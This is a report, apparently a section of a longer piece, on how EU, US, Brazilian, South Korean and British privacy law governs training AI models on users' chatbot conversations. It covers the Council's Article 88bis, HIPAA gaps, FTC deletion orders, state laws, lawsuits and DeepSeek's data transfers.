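In a February 2026 opinion, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed a narrower definition of personal data. They favoured the clause on AI training on condition that legislators added safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026), a Brussels news service. This is consistent with the EDPB's earlier opinion that companies can already rely on legitimate interest for AI if they pass the three-step test.

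The member states were at first more sceptical than the regulators. Their first compromise text left the AI provisions unresolved, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (March 2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The second, dated 15 April, rejected Article 88c. That rejection turned out not to be final, despite Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

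EU governments had planned to agree on a position in late June. They took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, as the Czech industry association AAVIT reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and in September a leaked Irish draft brought the AI clause back under a new number, Article 88bis.

ETUCE, which represents European teachers' unions, found in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the leaked draft lacked safeguards from the Commission's version, including those on children, data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. Several governments also objected, according to Stroebele Romero's article *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real people's data and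 to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not contain rules for a particular technology. By early October the draft mentioned the right to object again.

Ireland's role drew criticism because so many of the affected companies have their European headquarters there. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) described a reception that Google held in Brussels for the Irish presidency while protesters stood across the street. The DPC, however, is independent of the Irish government. Six weeks after the government brokered the Council's agreement, the DPC told companies that they could not train on private messages.

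### What the Council's text would change

The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, summarises Article 88bis as allowing companies to rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when developing or operating an AI system or model. The table compares the current law with the two proposals.

| Question | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
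|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company train without consent? | Yes, if it passes the three-step test | Yes, and Article 88c would say so | Yes, and Article 88bis would say so |
| Can people object? | Yes, on grounds relating to their own situation; the company can refuse for compelling reasons | Yes, unconditionally | Yes, under the existing rules, whichever legal ground the company uses |
| Can special category data be in the training set? | Only under one of the existing exceptions | Yes, if the company tries to avoid it and removes what it finds | Yes, if it is there incidentally; the company must delete what it finds or, where that is technically impossible, keep it from outputs and third parties |
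| Is coded data personal? | It depends on who can identify the person | Not for a company that cannot identify the person | Same definition as today, with a new article on coded data |
| When must a company report a data breach to its regulator? | Within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Within 96 hours, if the risk is high | Within 96 hours, if the risk is high |

Article 88bis would probably change less for ordinary personal data than the debate about it suggests. Legitimate interest includes the three-step test, and Cornelißen concludes that companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights. But the clause could influence the result of that assessment. The teachers' unions argue that naming AI in the law would create a presumption that it is valuable to society, which would favour companies in every later assessment.

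The exception for special category data would matter more. At present, a company that trains on chats has no obvious exception that covers the diagnoses in them. Under the Council's text, the company could argue that its data included the genetics clinic's letter incidentally. If the company found the letter before training, it would have to delete the letter. If it found the letter afterwards, it could probably keep the model unchanged and filter its answers, which does not remove anything from the weights.

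Much would depend on how "incidentally" is interpreted. Zaman and Hoque found that health data is common in chatbot conversations, so a company that trains on those conversations knows they will contain it, even if it does not look for it. Critics could argue that data a company expects to receive is not incidental, and companies could reply that the exception would otherwise be useless for chatbots. The courts will have to decide what the word covers if legislators do not.

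The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data but added rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes. Coded data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it, much as the EU's highest court held in the Banco Popular case. If that recipient passed the data to someone who could identify them, it would become personal again. Processors would always remain under the GDPR, so OpenAI could not use this rule to exempt contractors who review chats for it. A separate company that bought coded conversations to train its own model might be exempt, if nothing in the text identified anyone.

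Regulators would also learn about fewer breaches under the new reporting threshold. One of the Garante's complaints against OpenAI was that it had not reported the March 2023 bug. Under the Council's text, OpenAI could have argued that it did not need to report the bug because showing strangers the titles of some chats did not create a high risk.

### Simplification or expropriation

Ministers defended the agreement mainly on economic grounds. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, by White, quotes Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, as saying the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" while preserving existing policy goals. The Council's press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026), also presents the package as simplification. White reports that the Council describes its AI changes as clarifying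 the legal ground for processing personal data and the need for appropriate safeguards.

There is a case for clearer rules, because companies, regulators and courts have argued for years about legitimate interest. The Cologne judges and Hamburg's authority disagreed about when Meta's users could have expected AI training. Such uncertainty is harder for a small European developer without a large legal department than for Meta. But Article 88bis would not settle the hardest of these questions, because companies and courts would still have to weigh the interests in each case.

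noyb sees the clause as a transfer of rights. In noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the agreement, its founder Max Schrems called it "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the interests of AI companies would generally override people's right to data protection, including the rights of people who have never used an AI tool and whose data is decades old. It also dismisses the safeguards that the Council added. They refer to the right to object and to companies' general duty to take protective measures, both of which the GDPR already contains.

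noyb is largely right about the safeguards. The Council's version of the right to object is weaker than the Commission's, because a company could refuse an objection if it had compelling reasons. The reference may add a little, since Cornelißen reports that it would apply to AI processing on any legal ground, whereas today the right mainly covers legitimate interest and public tasks.

noyb's claim that AI processing would "automatically" become lawful is harder to accept. If the clause refers to legitimate interest as the GDPR defines it, a company would still fail the test when people's rights outweigh its interest. The DPC could probably still object to training on private messages, although companies would have a new argument against such objections. noyb's complaint makes more sense as a prediction that companies would treat the clause as permission and regulators would find it harder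 to refuse them, which is plausible because the balancing test is already vague.

noyb's economic objection is also strong. Most European companies have neither the data nor the money to compete with Google or Meta, so permission to train on existing data is worth most to those who already hold it. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative who is one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, draws a different conclusion. According to Stroebele Romero, Salla believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data, and would prefer that European companies use it.

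### Germany's vote and the next steps

Accounts of Germany's position seem to conflict. noyb says that the Council approved the AI clause "with the support of Germany", but Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (netzpolitik.org) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

Germany's vote against the package should not be counted as a vote against AI training, because the governments voted on the whole package and not on Article 88bis alone. Germany's reported objections concerned other matters. It wanted an assessment of the effects of the new cookie rules, and according to Cornelißen it thought the package protected trade secrets too weakly. It had wanted to go further than the Irish draft on AI. In *KI* (2026), from September, noyb published German proposals that would have limited people's rights to information, correction and deletion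 when they deal with AI companies. Germany also delayed the vote to propose exempting some businesses, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether.

The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 deadline that its heads of government set in March. Members have tabled more than 1,500 amendments. Salla and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, share the work of reconciling them. Kaljurand said at a consumer organisation's event that there could be "no compromises" on data protection. Negotiations with the Council and the Commission can begin only after the Parliament agrees its position, and any part of Article 88bis may change before then. Until a new law takes effect, companies that train on Europeans' conversations must comply with the current GDPR.

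## The law in the United States and other countries

Most of the large chatbot companies are American, but the United States has no general law like the GDPR that protects personal data regardless of who holds it. Congress has instead regulated particular kinds of organisation, such as banks, schools and hospitals. In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out that the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers only data held by organisations such as health care providers and insurers. Consumer protection law, state laws and private lawsuits provide some protection where these laws don't apply.

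### The same letter inside and outside HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) binds health insurers, most health care providers and the clearinghouses that process their claims. It also binds their "business associates", the firms that handle patients' data for them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, publishes a guide for developers called the *Mobile Health Apps Interactive Tool*. The guide explains that HIPAA probably does not apply to records in any other company's app, even if they came from a hospital.

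If the genetics clinic were American and its secretary summarised the letter using an AI service under the clinic's contract, the AI company would be a business associate. It would have to keep the letter secure, report breaches to the clinic and use the letter only as the contract and HIPAA allow. The contract could let the company de-identify the letter and train on it. One accepted method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including those of relatives, so the company would have to remove the sibling's name. The company must also know of no way the remaining text could identify someone, which could be a problem if the illness is rare.

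If the recipient pastes the same letter into a personal ChatGPT account, HIPAA does not apply to OpenAI. The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the law, addressed a similar case in 2019. It explained in *Does a HIPAA covered entity that fulfills an individual’s request to transmit* that records a hospital sends to an app at the patient's request lose HIPAA's protection when they arrive, unless the app's maker is itself a covered body or works for one. The hospital is not liable if the app later suffers a breach, but it could be if it had supplied the app.

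### The health features of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity all released health products between January and March 2026. In *The health AI agent rush*, Christakis finds that each can connect to a user's medical records and fitness devices, and that none operates as a covered entity under HIPAA. All five companies promised not to train on the health data and kept health conversations separate from ordinary chats.

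Christakis warns that these promises are narrower than they sound. A company that promises not to train "foundation models", the large general models behind a chatbot, can still use data for product analytics and other improvements. Amazon, for example, describes training on "abstracted patterns" that do not directly identify anyone. Four of the five companies said little or nothing about which staff could read the conversations. Christakis also notes that a company can change its privacy policy at any time.

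Within months, OpenAI weakened its promise not to train on users' health conversations. In January, it said that it did not train its foundation models on conversations in its new health space. In July, it opened the feature to adults across the United States and let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. It then promised in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) not to train on the records or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's training setting. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, limits that promise to the synced records. OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to the records, and content derived from them, to improve its models if the user's training setting allows it.

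A conversation about a health record often contains much of the same information as the record. If someone asks ChatGPT what last week's cholesterol result means, the answer will probably repeat the result. OpenAI trains on conversations in personal accounts by default, so a person who connected their records in August may now have to change a setting to get the protection that OpenAI promised them in July.

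The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule gives some protection against leaks from such products. It covers most health apps outside HIPAA, and it counts both hacking and unauthorised sharing of identifiable health information as breaches. In 2023 the prescription discount service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of passing users' health data to Facebook, Google and others without reporting it. The rule applies to records that can draw on several sources, so it fits Health in ChatGPT well but an ordinary chat about symptoms less well.

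### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's main power is to enforce a general prohibition on unfair or deceptive business practices. In *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), FTC staff warned that a company may break the law if it loosens its data practices, for instance by starting to train AI on users' data, and tells people only through a hidden, retroactive change to its terms. The staff cited two cases. In 2004 the agency charged Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme Hooked on Phonics, with changing its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company.

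The FTC staff's warning concerns changes that are both hidden and retroactive. Anthropic's 2025 change avoided both problems, because Anthropic showed every user a pop-up and left out old chats unless people resumed them. OpenAI's November change to its health promise is harder to judge. OpenAI published it in a dated notice that also tells people where to turn training off. But under the notice, OpenAI "may" email users about material changes and does not commit to doing so, and the text does not exempt conversations that people had while the July promise applied. If OpenAI trains on those conversations without having told people clearly, it would be close to the conduct that the FTC staff described.

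The blog post is staff guidance and does not bind a court. It was published while Lina Khan led the FTC under President Biden, and Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reports that the agency has since removed at least three other posts on AI from that period.

The FTC has nevertheless continued to apply this principle since the change of government. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC alleges OkCupid data sharing amounted to a deceptive practice*, the agency accused OkCupid of breaking its own privacy policy by giving users' photos, locations and demographic details to Clarifai, an AI company in which an OkCupid founder had invested. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) quotes Christopher Mufarrige, who heads consumer protection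 at the FTC, as saying that the agency "enforces the privacy promises that companies make".

The settlement also shows how little such a case may cost a company. OkCupid handed over the data in 2014, and the FTC alleged that OkCupid and Match spent years concealing this and tried to obstruct the investigation. The settlement permanently bars them from misrepresenting how they use personal data but includes no fine. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general prohibition, though it can when a company breaks a specific rule or an earlier order.

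Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said that ChatGPT is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises" (EPIC, *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026). This is broadly right at the federal level, and it gives companies a reason to promise little. If a company says from the start that it trains on chats, the FTC has no promise to enforce, although it could still try to show that the training was unfair.

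### Orders to delete models

The FTC can also seek the deletion of models that a company built with improperly obtained data. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy any algorithms developed from Facebook users' data. The 2021 Everalbum case established this approach for AI. The company ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, which it sold to other businesses. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled people about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and that it had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and every face recognition model it had developed with users' pictures.

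| Company and year | Data | Models the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos in a storage app | Face recognition models developed with users' photos or videos |
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, 2022 | Details of children using a diet app, collected without parents' consent | Any algorithm derived from the data |
| Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, 2023 | Customers' private videos, some of which staff had watched | Models derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
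| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, 2023 | Images from face recognition in its shops | Models derived from those images |

A deletion order, unlike a fine, takes away the product the company built from the data, and does not rely on machine unlearning.

As of early December 2026, no such order appears to have covered a large language model. The companies in these cases mostly gave up narrow models that they could replace. A chatbot company would lose a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and it would fight the order in court, where a judge might find it disproportionate if the unlawful data made up a tiny share of the training set. The government has also moved to loosen restrictions on AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the FTC to review earlier orders and seek to change those that unduly burden AI, and that December the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an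 AI writing tool.

A narrower order would be more realistic. If a company had used the chats only in post-training, the FTC could require it to repeat that stage without them. This would be expensive but would not destroy the product.

A company may also delete models without an order against it. Clarifai deleted about three million OkCupid photos and the face recognition models it had trained on them, and certified this to the FTC on 7 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. It had held the photos for more than 11 years.

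### California

State laws provide the strongest general protection. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020 and strengthened in 2023, gives the state's residents rights against larger businesses, including the rights to see, correct and delete their personal data. Its category of sensitive information resembles the GDPR's special category data but also includes account passwords, precise location, immigration status and the contents of private messages.

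The act lets businesses use sensitive information without asking first. People can tell a business to use this information only for what they would expect from the service and a few other purposes, but this right does not apply if the business is not using the information to infer things about them. An AI company could argue that the right does not cover training on a diagnosis, because it does so only to improve its answers and not to learn about the patient.

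People can also opt out of the sale of their data and of its sharing for targeted advertising. Neither opt-out applies when a company trains its own model on its users' chats, so the training switches in ChatGPT and Claude go beyond what these opt-outs require. California's privacy regulator considered a right to refuse some kinds of AI training in a 2024 draft of its rules on automated decisions, but dropped it before the final rules took effect in January 2026. The final rules generally require businesses that process sensitive information to assess the risks in writing, but give them until the end of 2027 to do so for activities already under way.

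Whether training is a permitted purpose depends on an expectations test like the one in Europe. A business may use data for the purpose it collected it for, or for another disclosed purpose that fits the context. The act lists improving a service among legitimate business purposes, so a company that clearly discloses training on chats has a good argument that it is permitted. The argument is weaker for the genetics letter, because the regulator's rules take into account how sensitive the data is, where it came from and what the person it concerns would expect, and the sibling did not expect this use. Even so, the sibling may be unable to have the letter deleted, because the right to deletion covers only data that the business collected *from* the person asking.

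California has gone further than Hamburg's data protection authority on the disputed question of whether AI models can contain personal information. Since January 2025, the act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. A model that can reproduce someone's phone number may therefore contain personal information, though the amendment does not explain how a company should delete it. Residents can sue under the act only over certain data breaches, so they otherwise depend on the state's attorney general and regulator to enforce it.

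### Other states

By April 2026, 21 states had general privacy laws, according to *SECURE Data Act* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. New laws take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027, and a broader one takes effect in Vermont in 2028, according to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026). Several states are stricter than California on health data. Virginia and Texas, for example, require consent before a business processes sensitive data. Maryland allows such processing only if it is strictly necessary for something the person has asked for, a condition that would be hard to meet for model training. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required businesses to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models.

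Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers health data that HIPAA leaves out. It applies to any information that identifies a person's past, present or future health, including conclusions software draws from other facts. For example, the act would apply if a company worked out that a user was pregnant from questions about cheese and maternity pay. A company needs consent to collect more of this data than the service requires, and general terms of use do not count as consent. People can have their data deleted, including from backups, and can sue. OpenAI acknowledges in its November notice that data in its health feature may fall under this law and a similar one in Nevada.

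A company that trains by default on health conversations with people in Washington would have difficulty showing that the training was necessary to answer their questions. Read literally, the act allows processing without consent only for a service that the person described in the data has requested. On that reading, the chatbot could not lawfully process the genetics letter at all without the sibling's consent, because the sibling requested nothing. A literal reading of Article 9 produces the same awkward result in Europe. The act had produced few court decisions by late 2025, so companies have little guidance on how broadly judges will interpret it.

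### Lawsuits over training

People who sue over AI training in the United States usually rely on wiretapping laws. California's Invasion of Privacy Act, from 1967, allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss, so a case on behalf of 100,000 people could be worth $500 million. But the act is aimed at eavesdroppers, and it is difficult to describe OpenAI as one when someone typing a message to ChatGPT is communicating with OpenAI itself. Claims have done better when people thought they were talking to someone other than the AI company.

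In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon and Hulu complained that Google's software had listened to and transcribed their calls. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let the case continue, holding that the callers needed to allege only that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI, not that it had done so. In August 2025 another judge allowed a similar claim against ConverseNow, whose software takes telephone orders for restaurants. Both rulings decided only that the claims could go ahead. Other judges have required evidence that the company had used the calls for its own purposes.

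It is hard to prove from outside that a company has trained AI on personal data, as a case against LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, shows. In January 2025 a paying customer sued, alleging that LinkedIn had shared private messages with other companies to train AI. The suit sought $1,000 for each person affected under a federal law on stored communications. The suspicion was based largely on changes to LinkedIn's privacy policy. LinkedIn denied the claim and showed the customer's lawyers evidence that it had not shared private messages for AI training. They withdrew the case nine days after filing it.

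Two later complaints concerned the communications of people who had not chosen to use an AI tool. In August 2025 a man sued Otter, a service that transcribes online meetings, alleging that it had recorded him without his consent, although he had no account, and used such recordings to train its software. In November 2025 another complaint accused Google of switching on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet without users' knowledge, giving it access to their private messages. Google said it does not train Gemini on the content of Gmail. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled after a full trial that training a model on users' conversations was unlawful.

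### Prospects for a federal law

Congress has tried repeatedly to pass a general privacy law. In 2022 a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. A second bill, from leading members of both parties, failed in 2024. Both would have overridden many state laws. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that opposition from California and other states helped defeat such proposals.

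House Republicans introduced a third bill, the SECURE Data Act, on 22 April 2026. It would give people rights to access, correct and delete their data, and to opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising, according to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026). Like California's, these opt-outs would not stop a company from training on its own users' chats. The bill would also replace state laws with a single national standard, which could remove some stricter state protections. Republicans defend this because businesses currently have to follow dozens of different rules.

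Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy lists federal privacy law among the subjects that committees might take up. Frank Pallone, who is in line to lead the House committee responsible, says he wants to "rein in Big Tech". But the argument over state laws will continue, and a bill would need some Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, so hearings are more likely than a law in the short term. Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, expects Congress to examine closely what the FTC "chooses not to do" about AI and privacy.

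### Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Brazil has a general data protection law modelled partly on the GDPR. On 2 July 2024 its data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' public posts to train AI. The ANPD found that Meta had probably relied on an inadequate legal ground, had told people too little, had made objecting too difficult and was using children's data without proper safeguards. The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day, which was small compared with Meta's revenue of about $450 million a day, but Meta complied and temporarily withdrew its generative AI features from Brazil.

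The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August 2024, after Meta agreed to notify people by email and in its apps, simplify its objection form and open it to people without accounts. Meta also had to leave out the data of users under 18 until the authority finished its investigation. Meta could then train on adults' posts unless people objected, much as it later could in the EU.

An earlier case in South Korea involved more intimate data. Scatter Lab ran apps that analysed people's relationships from their messages on KakaoTalk, the country's most popular messaging service. It used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people to develop Lee Luda, a chatbot with the personality of a young woman, which it released in December 2020. Lee Luda's replies came from a database of sentences that real people had written, and users soon noticed what looked like real names and addresses in them. Scatter Lab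 withdrew the chatbot within weeks.

In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103 million won, about $93,000. The company's terms said it would use data to develop new services, but the commission held that users could not have understood from them that their private messages would be used to build a chatbot. Many of the messages came from friends and partners who had never used the company's apps. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded some of the users damages of up to 400,000 won each, less than $300.

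The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main rules after it left the EU, including the three-step test for legitimate interest. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has worked mainly through negotiation. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on British adults' public posts after the ICO raised concerns. Meta went ahead that September with a simpler objection form and more time for users to object. The ICO said that it had not approved the training and that Meta was still responsible for showing that the training was lawful.

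LinkedIn began using British members' data for AI training by default before it updated its privacy policy. It stopped in September 2024 after the ICO intervened, then resumed in November 2025 with advance notice and an opt-out. It says it does not use private messages. In both cases, British users gained time and better information, but the companies kept training switched on by default.

### DeepSeek and conversations that cross borders

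Most people outside the United States who use a chatbot send their conversations to another country. The GDPR restricts such transfers because a foreign government or company might treat the data in ways that European law forbids. A company may transfer data freely if the European Commission has found that the destination protects personal data adequately. Otherwise, the company normally needs safeguards such as standard contract terms, and must check that the destination's laws don't undermine them. American companies can receive data without these extra safeguards by joining a scheme that the Commission approved in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld the scheme in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

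The Commission has made no such finding for China, where DeepSeek stores its users' conversations. Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with the intelligence services, and contract terms cannot change that. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek was transferring Germans' data unlawfully. DeepSeek had not responded to a request to comply or withdraw its app, so the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving them to decide whether to remove it.

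In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 while the Personal Information Protection Commission investigated. The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the service, but accepted that it did not need to send the prompts and had stopped sending them on 10 April.

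The commission told DeepSeek to have the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine destroyed, to establish a lawful basis for its transfers, and to publish a privacy policy in Korean. During the investigation, DeepSeek added a way to opt out of training. Downloads resumed at the end of April. The commission cannot easily check from Seoul whether a company in China has destroyed the prompts.

Transfer rules do not fit chatbots well because the user sends the data. According to EDPB guidelines, a person who gives data directly to a foreign company is not making a transfer under the GDPR, though the transfer rules can apply when that company passes the data to someone else. The United States has a similar gap. Since April 2025, Justice Department rules have restricted bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to buyers linked to China. The rules do not count it as a sale when the recipient collects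 data directly from the people concerned, so they do not prevent DeepSeek from receiving what Americans type into its app.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so people can use the models without sending anything to China. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers keeps the prompts there, and a person who uses one through an American hosting service sends the prompts to that service.
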